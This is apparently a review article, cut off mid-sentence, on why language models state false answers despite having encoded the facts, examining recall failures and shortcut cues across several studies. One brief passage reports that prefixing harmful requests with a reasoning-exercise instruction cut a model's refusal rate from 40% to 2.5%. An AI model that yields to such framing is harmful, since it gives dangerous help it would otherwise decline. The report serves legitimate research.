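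Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have encoded. It made correct answers more consistent, which it would not do if it only added variety to the answers so that one happened to be right. It also recovered at most a fifth of the facts that a model had not encoded, although a model that was deducing facts from others should have been able to work out some of those too.

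Larger models encoded more facts but did not always recall them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share that it had encoded but could not recall even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the obscure ones. Some errors about obscure facts therefore look like missing knowledge but are recall failures. This does not contradict Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once in the training text, because even a little-read Wikipedia page covers a fairly prominent subject.

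A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly, which makes recall failures easy to find. Suppose a model passed each test with 90% probability, independently of the others and whether or not it saw the article. It would pass at least one of the two tasks 99% of the time and all four questions 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A third of the facts would look like recall failures even though the context made no difference. Real scores for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but the number of questions still matters. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but failed one of the two direct questions for only 17%.

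Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that reproducing a fact once shows that it is stored, whereas real knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. When they raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, leading models had still encoded nearly all the facts. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the high encoding rates, though the article does narrow the possible answers. The definitions are reasonable, but the gap between them does not measure how often someone asking a single question would get a false answer.

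### Well-known facts under a different prompt

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test of whether a model has the knowledge. In its procedure, WACK, the model first answers each question six times after a neutral prompt with three worked examples. One answer is the model's most probable one, and the other five are generated with some randomness. If all six are right, the fact counts as well known. If none are right, the model counts as ignorant of it. The paper leaves out the roughly 5% of questions with mixed results.

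They used two large sets of questions, TriviaQA, which comes from quizzes, and Natural Questions, which comes from Google searches. The models were open ones with seven to nine billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model then answered its well-known questions again after one of four other prompts:

- The "truthful" prompt tells the model to be accurate.
- The "persona" prompt has a character, such as an anxious grandmother, ask for help with some very hard questions.
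- The "Alice-Bob" prompt is a misspelled story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test.
- The "snowballing" prompt shows three questions with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

The models got between 4% and 24% of the well-known questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of questions. Even after the truthful prompt, they got 4–5% of the TriviaQA questions and 8–12% of the Natural Questions wrong. For example, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after that prompt. The snowballing prompt led to the most errors, 11–18% on TriviaQA and 16–24% on Natural Questions.

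The errors after the truthful prompt are the most surprising, because nothing in that prompt encourages a mistake. But it also had one worked example instead of three, which may have changed the answers by itself. The exact answer also had to appear within the first five tokens, so a model that began with a longer phrase could be marked wrong even if its answer was correct. Part of the 4–12% may therefore reflect a change in format.

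The snowballing results have another possible explanation. After three wrong answers in a row, a model trained to predict text may give a fourth because that continues the pattern. It would then have the knowledge but fail to give it, for a reason that has little to do with ordinary questions.

Simhi and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to be factual and precise despite any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the known-fact errors but only 0.8–3.2% of the errors from ignorance. An instruction can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so the difference supports their distinction. The difference also results partly from how they sorted the questions, since the known-fact group consists of questions that the model had already answered correctly after a different prompt.

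The model made many of its errors after the truthful prompt, which is almost the same as the added instruction. Adding the instruction to that prompt still corrected 17–34% of those errors. The instruction's meaning is unlikely to explain this, because the model had already received it. More likely, the right answer was only slightly ahead of a wrong one for many of these questions, and small changes in wording could change which one the model gave.

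The three models mostly failed on different questions. Among the facts that both models in a pair knew well, Simhi and colleagues divided the number both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The result was between 0.1 and 0.36 for the two prompts they compared, persona and snowballing. An investigator therefore has to test the model that made the error, because another model's success on the question is weak evidence about the one that failed.

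### Two probes and a choice

The test closest to the case of the chemist uses questions about the specific facts that an answer depends on. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) created the TrapQA benchmark in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its larger part, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, and the other part covers everyday decisions. They started with the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and kept only the most similar 0.01% of pairs. For each pair, Gemini then wrote a description that broadly fitted both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them.

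One question describes a prominent theoretical physicist and mathematician who was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the model also answers two short factual questions, called probes, about whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. An error is a known-fact error if the model chose the wrong scientist but answered both probes correctly.

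Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a low level of thinking, chose the wrong scientist 699 times, or on 23.90% of the questions. It answered both probes correctly for 76.34% of the questions, and it still chose wrongly on 18.99% of those. The number of known-fact errors follows from these figures:

2,925 × 0.7634 ≈ 2,233 questions with both probes right

2,233 × 0.1899 ≈ 424 known-fact errors

424 / 699 ≈ 60.66% of all errors

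In most of the remaining 275 errors, Claude had answered one of the two probes correctly. It got both wrong in only nine.

The 18.99% and the 60.66% both describe the same 424 errors, but the first is a share of the questions where Claude had the facts and the second is a share of its mistakes. The two can point in opposite directions when models are compared:

| Model and setting | Errors | Known-fact errors | As a share of errors | As a share of all questions |
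|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 699 | 424 | 60.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 182 | 66 | 36.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 1,089 | 600 | 55.1% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 309 | 140 | 45.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 73 | 57 | 78.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 92 | 74 | 80.4% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 344 | 198 | 57.6% | 6.8% |
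| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 300 | 159 | 53.0% | 5.4% |

Known-fact errors made up the largest share of Gemini's mistakes, but at low thinking Gemini made fewer of them than any other model. It answered both probes correctly for 97% of the questions, so nearly any mistake it made would be about a fact it could state. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

Hu and colleagues then repeated the questions with both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. Claude's errors at low thinking fell from 699 to 5. Six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst, DeepSeek without reasoning, produced 99. The questions are therefore clear enough to answer, and the models can compare two scientists when the prompt includes the facts. They have difficulty recalling and applying the relevant facts when the prompt gives only the names.

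The probes are better designed than the follow-up questions in the snowballing experiment, because the right answers in each pair are one "yes" and one "no", so a model that always says no gets only one right. But a model that knows one fact and guesses the other at random will still get both right half the time. At low thinking, Claude got exactly one probe right for 667 questions. If most of those came from guessing, it probably also guessed right on several hundred others, and some of the 424 errors would then reflect ignorance. Asking each probe several times in different words would help to separate knowledge from luck.

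The pairs were also chosen to be confusing, so the 14.5% rate applies only to choices between very similar scientists. Ordinary questions about scientists seldom involve such a close alternative. Hu and colleagues make no claim about how often these errors occur in everyday use.

### Supplying the start of the answer

A model may also fail at the start of its answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) compare this to how people can sometimes recall a word after hearing its first sound. Their method, first-token cueing, starts the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue. This token is a hint from the experimenters, unlike a shortcut cue, which is already part of the question.

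The experiment covered 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and three sets of English questions. When an answer is a single token, the hint gives it away completely, so the main results cover only answers of two or more tokens. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was 40–50% in all but the three weakest models, and it did not shrink in the largest ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first token alone fixed more errors than all the longer hints combined.

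A random token in the same place made every model less accurate. In further checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a standard opening phrase made no difference. The improvement therefore depends on the correct token, but that token gives information about the answer. Sok and colleagues point out that someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it. A token can also be a large part of a word, such as "Leon" in "Leonardo".

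They had the models reason through each question 16 times without the hint, to look for evidence of knowledge that does not depend on it. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of the 16 attempts was right for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The hint and the reasoning thus tend to recover the same answers. But one success in 16 is weak evidence of knowledge, especially when a question has few plausible answers. Sok and colleagues describe one success in 16 as the standard that Calderon and colleagues used for encoded knowledge, but WikiProfile tests encoding without thinking, because a model can sometimes reason its way to an answer it has not stored.

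Their most careful test compares the right first token with a wrong one. They paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a place or a date, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They chose pairs in which the model had given the two tokens about equal probability and the right token was not among its main candidates. If the first token only supplied information, a model asked for an Olympic city should continue "L" for London as confidently as "P" for Paris. In four models, the right token led to the more confident continuation for 60–67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

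This is good evidence that the models had some knowledge they were not using, but it applies to a minority of the questions. If a model recognises the right start for some questions and splits evenly on the rest because it has no preference, it needs to recognise only between a fifth and a third of all the questions to reach 60–67% overall. The result therefore falls well short of showing that every error the hint corrects is a recall failure.

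Recognising the right start was also not enough for a model to find it. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it was most confident in. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one character led to the right answer, but the method helped little because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer.

### Why the rates differ

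These procedures give very different estimates of how often models fail to use what they know, partly because some results are percentages of the facts a model knew and others are percentages of its errors. The table below converts both to one scale where the published figures allow it. For WikiProfile, an error means failing at least one of the four questions.

| Procedure | Evidence that the model had the knowledge | Error rate when it had the knowledge | Share of errors made despite the knowledge |
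|---|---|---|---|
| WikiProfile (GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, no thinking) | Passes at least one of two tasks with the article | 26–35% | 88–93% |
| WACK | Answers correctly six times out of six | 4–24% | Not measured |
| Scientist QA | Answers both probes correctly | 2–34% | 36–80% |
| First-token cueing | Completes the answer after its first token | Not measured | About 20–50% |

The highest shares come from WikiProfile, which combines the most generous test for having a fact with the strictest test for knowing it. These shares also depend on which facts are tested. A model that has encoded 98% of the facts in a benchmark can make few mistakes from ignorance, so nearly all its mistakes will look like recall failures. The same model would show a lower share on questions about unpublished research or little-known local businesses, because it would lack more of the answers.

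None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary use. Such an estimate would require a representative sample of the questions people ask, with probes for the facts behind each answer. Simhi and colleagues come closest in one respect, since Natural Questions consists of real searches, but they used small models from 2024 and altered the prompts to provoke errors. The four procedures do show that missing knowledge cannot account for all false answers, even in models much stronger than those.

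### What else keeps knowledge out of an answer

Even a perfect test of knowledge would not show that a shortcut caused a model's wrong answer, because the direction of a question can be enough to prevent recall. In the larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested, 40–50% of the failures involved only the reverse questions. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74.0%. Yet when the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. A model that has mostly read about Love and Money in articles about the band may struggle to name the band when asked about Paterson, even if no cue favours another answer.

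Some questions also require more computation than the model does before it answers. In Scientist QA, a model that does not think first has to recall facts about two people and compare them before it writes a name. With more thinking, Claude's known-fact errors fell from 424 to 66. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that models like GPT-4 cannot determine in a single step whether a large number is prime. When they added an instruction to think step by step, the error rate on those questions fell to 10% or less. But thinking might also help a model override a misleading cue, so the improvement is compatible with both explanations.

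A model's earlier mistakes can also lead it to make further ones. Once GPT-4 had wrongly said that 9677 was not prime, a false factorisation was the natural way to continue, even though it could reject the same factorisation elsewhere. Its knowledge that 13 is not a factor concerned only this supporting claim, so showing that GPT-4 had that knowledge does not explain why it got the original question wrong.

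Hu and colleagues favour a shortcut explanation, in which associations common in the pretraining text override the fact that decides the question. They acknowledge that their results do not establish this, because they could not inspect the training data or measure how common the associations were. They did test one possible shortcut, a preference for the more famous scientist. In all eight settings, the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame alone does not explain the mistakes.

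To show that a shortcut caused a wrong answer, an investigator has to identify a specific cue that favours that answer, then test whether changing only the cue changes the answer. For the chemist, the knowledge test would show only that the model can say "Argentina". The investigator would still have to find out whether the surname Rossi led the model to say "Italian-born", for instance by changing the surname and keeping the rest of the biography the same.

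## Finding the cue behind a false answer

When a model describes an Argentine-born chemist named Rossi as Italian, the surname is an obvious cue to suspect. The cue behind many other false answers is harder to identify. It may be an unrelated word in the prompt, the familiarity of a claim, the grammar of the question or the style of the writing, and a test designed for one of these can easily miss the others.

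### Words that often appear together

Some early studies looked for words that often accompany the answer. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) examined BERT and similar models, which learn by filling in hidden words. In a sentence about Columbus, for example, the model has to fill in his date of death, 20 May 1506. The researchers then hid a few more words and recorded how far the right date dropped in the model's ranking of possible answers. They compared the effects of hiding the words that settle the answer ("Columbus" and "died"), the words nearest to the gap, and the words that most often accompany the answer in Wikipedia.

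Each ranking scored 1 if the right answer came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. Hiding the nearest words lowered the score of a standard BERT model by 0.41 on average. Hiding frequent companions of the answer lowered it by 0.18, hiding the deciding words by 0.16, and hiding random words by 0.11.

BERT therefore seemed to depend on the deciding words only slightly more than on random ones. But the sentence about Columbus also gives his birth date, which still identifies him when his name is hidden. The words next to a gap show what kind of answer fits, so hiding them would make even a model that had learned the facts less accurate.

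In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) compared the errors of GPT-J and other open models with the models' public training data, counting the documents in which two names both appear. When GPT-J had to say where Tim Mitchell was born, it answered London, which appeared with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appeared with it in 19. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did.

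That percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the right answer rarely appears with the subject, most plausible wrong answers will have higher counts, even if counts have no effect on what the model outputs. This alone would make the percentage rise as the right answer gets rarer, and it did rise, from 15% when the right answer was near the top of the ranking by count to 95% when it was at the bottom. In the other 62% of errors, the wrong answer did not appear with the subject more often than the right answer did, so those errors must have another explanation.

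Kang and Choi also ran what was in effect a cue-only test. A rule that always picked the candidate of the right type with the highest co-occurrence count got about 60% of the facts right. GPT-J did no better when restricted to the same candidates. Co-occurrence is a useful cue, but the study didn't change the names in the prompts, so it doesn't show that the counts caused the errors. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate such effects without retraining a model.

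Fine-tuning may produce the same bias. Zhang, Li and Wu report in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models taught new facts from a small amount of text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts themselves.

### Tracing an error to a few tokens

Counting co-occurrences requires a suspected pair of words. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, search the prompt for suspects automatically. They look for a subsequence, meaning some of the prompt's tokens in their original order but with gaps allowed. They define the strength of its association with a false output as

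Ψ = log [ P(false output | subsequence in the prompt) / P(false output) ]

This is zero if the subsequence makes no difference and positive if it makes the false output more likely.

In one example, the open model Olmo-7B was asked to name a successful singer born in New York, starting with "El". It wrote "Elton John", who was not born there, instead of "Elvis Crespo", who was. Adding a sentence saying that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" even more likely. John wrote songs for the film, and that association affected the answer even though the sentence was about not watching it.

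The search first makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "married". It runs the model on the variants and calculates which single tokens are most strongly associated with the false output. It then keeps the top 20, extends each by one token, and repeats the process with the longer subsequences.

To check the result, Sun and colleagues put the chosen tokens into new text and counted how often the same false output returned. They filled the gaps in four ways, ranging from random tokens to sentences written by ChatGPT. With subsequences half as long as the original prompt, Llama-70B repeated the error 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for tokens chosen by the best of the older methods. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

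This is better evidence than deleting words from a single prompt, because the trigger tokens have to produce the error in unrelated contexts. But the score does not subtract how often the model would give the same false output without them. Llama's results ranged from 19% on questions with a false premise to 87% on one type of numerical question. If a question has few likely answers, the model may repeat the same wrong one even when the trigger is absent.

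Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a link to a paper on the preprint server arXiv and asked for a summary. Without web access, it described a different, well-known paper on a training method called Adam. Pieces of the link, including the digits "1410", triggered this answer, and they did so even when the rest of the prompt was about a cat jumping over the moon. GPT-4o presumably made up an answer because it did not know which paper the number referred to, and the cue determined what it made up.

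Olmo's training text is public, so the researchers could calculate what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error, which makes the training text a plausible source of the association.

Finding a trigger does not prove that the model used a shortcut. The same search applied to the correct answer "France" might return "Paris" and "located", which are the words the model should use. The investigator still has to judge whether those words are relevant to the answer.

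### Familiar claims

A whole claim can also act as a cue if the model has learned that it is true. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this using NLI, where a model should judge only whether the premise entails the hypothesis. They gave the models LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B four worked examples and then a pair of sentences to judge.

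They first showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they called the hypothesis "attested", assuming that the training text had contained it in some form. They then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one that suited the same kinds of names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that Bush is a politician from Texas, but the new premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. After this change, the premise almost never entails the hypothesis.

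GPT-3.5 wrongly found an entailment for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely reduced its error rates, to 39.0% and 17.6%. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so later training can't be the sole cause of the bias.

McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% still entailed the hypothesis and another 3.8% were unclear. "Yes" was the correct answer when the premise entailed the hypothesis, so counting it as an error inflates the error rates. But such pairs could produce a gap of 22 percentage points only if they were heavily concentrated among the attested hypotheses.

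Another experiment changed the names without changing the right answer. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", whatever the place and product. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with their original names and 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X". With real but randomly chosen names, it recognised 66.5% if the names were rare and 55.3% if they were common. The model seems to have used the names to recall familiar facts. But the changes also made some sentences implausible, such as one about Helsinki exporting tons of Granny Smiths, and a model might reject them for that reason.

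The same study found a shortcut based on how common a phrase is. Specific phrases are usually rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one. For example, a drink that "consists chiefly of" alcohol also "contains" alcohol. A model could exploit this pattern by treating rarer phrases as entailing more common ones. To test this, McKenna and colleagues again used random premises, but replaced the names with placeholders so that the models could not rely on familiar claims. They used phrase counts from Google Books to estimate how common each phrase was in the training text. The models wrongly found an entailment 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the premise was the rarer phrase.

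On the original pairs, familiarity made a large difference to accuracy. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when familiarity pointed to the right answer and 10.8 when it pointed to the wrong one, while PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. But on a second, more varied dataset, PaLM's two scores differed by less than four points, so the size of the effect depends on the material as well as the model. A smaller test of GPT-4 showed the same pattern as the main experiment. None of these models is close to the current ones.

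If a staff handbook does not mention carrying over unused leave but many others allow it, an assistant answering questions from the handbook may wrongly report that this one does too. A simple check is to give the model an unrelated page and ask the same question. If it still answers that the document allows carrying over leave, it did not get that answer from the page.

### Sentence form

The grammar of a question can also suggest an answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a sentence's form by its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb, and tests a model with five versions of a prompt. The exact version uses wording from the training data. The synonym, antonym and disfluent versions keep the form but replace the words, and the paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the form.

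The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples to test whether models would learn a link between sentence form and subject matter. Each example linked two names, such as a place and its country or a person and their occupation, and each kind of relation had its own sentence form. A typical sentence was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". In testing, the model had to supply Y. In-domain tests used the same form for a relation as in training, while cross-domain tests used a form from a different relation.

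The table gives the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter model. The examples show how each version changes a simple question, but the test used longer sentences like the one above.

| Version | "Where is Paris located?" becomes | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 | 0.49 |
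| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.51 shows that the model had learned to rely on the sentence's form. Using a larger model did not help, since accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the smallest model and from 0.94 to 0.40 in the largest.

But many of the cross-domain errors may not have been false statements. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral wording, so only the names and the form of a sentence indicated which relation it was about. When a model had to say what the United Kingdom has "a fundamental association with", it was marked wrong for answering "England" instead of "London". The experiment shows that models can learn to infer the topic from the form, but its error rates don't measure how often this leads to false statements.

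The high score for antonyms is also weaker evidence that form can override meaning than Shaib and colleagues suggest, because one of the antonym versions more or less preserves the meaning it was supposed to reverse. It reads "X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with Y", and to lack detachment is to be attached.

For models trained by others, the researchers counted a prompt form as in-domain for an example if the model answered the example correctly with that form, and as cross-domain otherwise. They then tried the other versions. When the models classified the sentiment of tweets, accuracy on the synonym version was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o. Some of this gap would appear whatever the reason for the model's success, because a model that has just answered a question correctly will probably do so again when a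 few words change.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models were trained on the dataset the forms came from. They did not test reasoning models.

They also found that form can affect refusals. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When each request began with an instruction typical of the reasoning exercises in its training data, which contain no refusals, the model refused only 2.5%. But such an instruction changes the task as well as the form, and one taken from maths exercises raised the refusal rate to 48%.

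### The style of the source

Reliable and unreliable kinds of text often differ in style. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model groups the sources of its training text into "personas" with shared features, such as the formal style of encyclopedias and scientific writing. When a prompt resembles the writing of an unreliable group, the model may continue with the sort of claim that group would make, even if it has also learned the truth.

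In one study, a model's internal activations predicted better than chance whether its answer would be truthful, before it had written the answer. Fine-tuning on true answers to some questions also made the model more truthful about unrelated topics, as one would expect if it had adopted a more reliable persona. Models trained on artificial arithmetic data generalised truthfulness to new cases only when some sources in the data were reliable across many topics.

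These results fit the persona account, but they don't show that style was the cue. A model might instead have a general representation of truth, or be more confident about some questions than others. A direct test would be to ask the same question in the style of an encyclopedia and in the style of a careless forum post. The misspelled story about a weak student that Simhi and colleagues put before their questions comes close, but it doesn't isolate style because it also describes the student as weak.

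### Salient details

Sometimes the prompt contains all the information the model needs, but a conspicuous detail suggests the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Short distances usually go with walking, and the models follow that association instead of accounting for the purpose of the trip.

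TrapQA's section on everyday decisions has 500 two-option questions of this kind. Hu and colleagues took common word associations from a psychological database and used GPT to write situations in which those associations would mislead. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the question is whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. In another, the payroll office scans receipts but the toll agency needs the original for a refund, so payroll should get a copy.

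Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong answer on 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning on 36.4%. At least one of the four models got 211 of the 500 questions wrong. Because GPT wrote the questions and Claude checked them, small differences between the models don't mean much.

These error rates do not show that the intended cue caused each mistake, since a model might instead have misread the situation or misjudged what a mechanic needs. In the car wash example, an investigator could change the distance from 50 metres to five kilometres. Driving is right in both cases, so if the model switches from walking to driving, the distance determined its answer. The investigator could then keep the distance at 50 metres and replace the car wash with a café, which should make walking the right answer.

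### The theory behind TrapQA

Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a simplified account of how a model answers. It first picks out a "key", a feature that suggests what sort of problem it faces, such as "50 metres" or "car wash". The key leads to a "task", such as choosing transport by distance or getting a car cleaned, and the task leads to an answer. In practice the model gives some weight to every pair of key *k* and task *t*, and adds up their predictions:

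P(answer | prompt) = sum over all pairs of P(*k*, *t* | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, *k*, *t*)

Their main theorem considers one correct pair and one shortcut pair. It concludes that, approximately,

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≥ *F* × *C*

where *F* is how many times more frequent the shortcut pair is in the training text, and *C* is how many times more confidently it leads to its answer. Suppose that the association between short distances and walking is 20 times as frequent as the one between car washes and bringing a car, and that both lead to their answers with equal confidence. The odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of walking, a probability of about 95%.

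By Bayes' rule, the weight of one pair relative to another should depend on how frequent each was in training and how well each fits the prompt. This calculation leaves out the second factor because the theorem assumes that the prompt, beyond evoking the two keys, makes neither more plausible. If the prompt instead favoured the car-wash reading by 50 to 1, the odds of the wrong answer would be 20 to 50, a probability of about 29%.

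Most of the result comes from the assumptions. A shortcut pair is by definition more frequent than the correct pair, and it is also assumed to be at least as confident, so the model must give the wrong answer. If models worked this way, they would fail most questions designed to contain such a shortcut, but even DeepSeek, the weakest of the four, got 63.6% of the everyday questions right.

Hu and colleagues present the assumption as a simplification and also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any pair by at most *B*. In the worst case for the shortcut, the prompt multiplies the correct pair's weight by *B* and divides the shortcut's by *B*, so the shortcut is sure to win only if it is more than *B*² times as frequent as the correct pair. If *B* is 10, that is more than 100 times as frequent. This version is more believable, but they measured neither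 *B* nor the frequencies, so it can't be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

### Fame as a suspected cue

The theory can still be compared with the results for pairs of similar scientists, where the two names are the keys and the name that is more common in the training text should have an advantage. Hu and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame from the length of their Wikipedia page, its views from 2020 to 2025 and its number of external links. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of the questions.

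The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a preference for famous names would produce. At low thinking, Claude chose wrongly on 17.4% of those questions and 34.2% of the others. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the rates were 34.7% and 41.3%.

This does not completely rule out a preference for famous names, because models are also more accurate about famous people. To reject Einstein as the physicist who never won a Nobel Prize, a model has to recall that he won one, which is much easier than recalling the equivalent fact about an obscure chemist. This greater accuracy could hide a moderate preference for fame.

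The questions for which a model gave the same answer to both factual probes are a better test, because those answers gave it no basis for choosing between the scientists. A preference for fame should be most visible here, but the models chose the more famous scientist only 45–50% of the time. A general bias towards well-known names is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, as is any version of the theory in which models simply choose the more common name.

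A more specific association could still be the cause. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt about a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, with Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. A model might choose Einstein despite the "not" because his name often appears with "special relativity". Testing this would require counts of how often each scientist's name appears with each award, university or discovery, which page views do not provide.

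### Testing a single false answer

If an investigator suspects that the surname made the model write "Italian-born" in the chemist Rossi's biography, they can run the following tests in order.

1. Repeat the original request, perhaps 20 times, and count the errors. If 12 of the biographies say "Italian-born", a single correct one after a rewrite means very little.

2. Make changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the request or replacing a few words with synonyms. If the error often disappears, the answer was unstable to begin with. Investigators who skip this test may credit the cue with an effect that any change would have had.

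3. Look for suspects by replacing parts of the prompt one at a time, then put the parts that matter into new prompts. Replacing words is usually better than deleting them, because a deletion can damage the grammar as well as remove a cue. Some of the words that turn up will simply be the ones that ask the question.

4. Try the cue alone by asking where a chemist called Rossi was probably born. If the model says "Italy", it has learned the association, but that is also a reasonable guess and doesn't show what happened in the biography.

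5. Change the cue and keep the right answer. This is the most informative test and the easiest to get wrong. Replacing "Rossi" with "Müller" changes the person as well as the surname, so what the model knows about the chemist no longer applies. It is better to identify the same woman without her surname, for example by her best-known discovery, and to check that the model still knows who she is. Another option is to invent two chemists with identical Argentine backgrounds and different surnames. That controls the meaning, but it puts the birthplace in the prompt, so it tests whether the surname can override a stated fact instead of a remembered one.

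6. Keep the cue and change the right answer by requesting biographies of other chemists named Rossi whose birthplaces the model knows. If it also calls a Swiss-born Rossi Italian, the surname is a more likely cause than some detail of the first chemist's life. The sample must include people born outside Italy, since a model that relies on the surname will be right about the others.

7. If removing the surname makes no difference, remove several possible cues together. An Italian first name or a degree from Bologna could produce the same error, and each may be enough without the others. If the model still writes "Italian-born" when they are all gone, the investigator should look for another cause, such as a false biography in the training text.

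## Proving the cause by planting a cue in training data

Changing the surname in a request can show that a finished model relies on surnames, but not how it learned to. The training text may have linked Rossi with Italy so often that the model learned the association. But people called Rossi also differ from people called Müller in other ways, such as where they studied and how often people write about them. An investigator with a finished model can't change one of these differences in the training text while keeping the others the same.

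*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle in research on memorisation. A model may recite a sentence because it appeared many times in training or because it is simple, and researchers can rarely tell which by studying a finished model. Wei and colleagues therefore randomly choose which texts go into the training data and how many times each appears. Simple sentences are then no more likely than complicated ones to be repeated, so a consistent difference in how well the model recites rare and frequent texts must come from the repetition.

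To plant a cue, researchers invent people and train several models on facts about them, changing only how strongly surnames predict birthplaces. Because the facts are invented, the researchers also know exactly what each model has read. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that the frequency of any one real fact is hard to estimate even with full access to a modern training corpus. It uses invented facts about things like Hoibalbali, a cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

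### Invented people with informative surnames

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted the surname cue in training data. They generated profiles of 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. One of them, Gracie Tessa Howell, was born in Camden, New Jersey, and studied biomedical engineering.

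They assigned each surname a usual value for an attribute, such as a usual birthplace, and controlled the strength of the link with a number ρ between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person gets the surname's usual value. Otherwise the value is drawn at random from all *n* possibilities, which include the usual one, so

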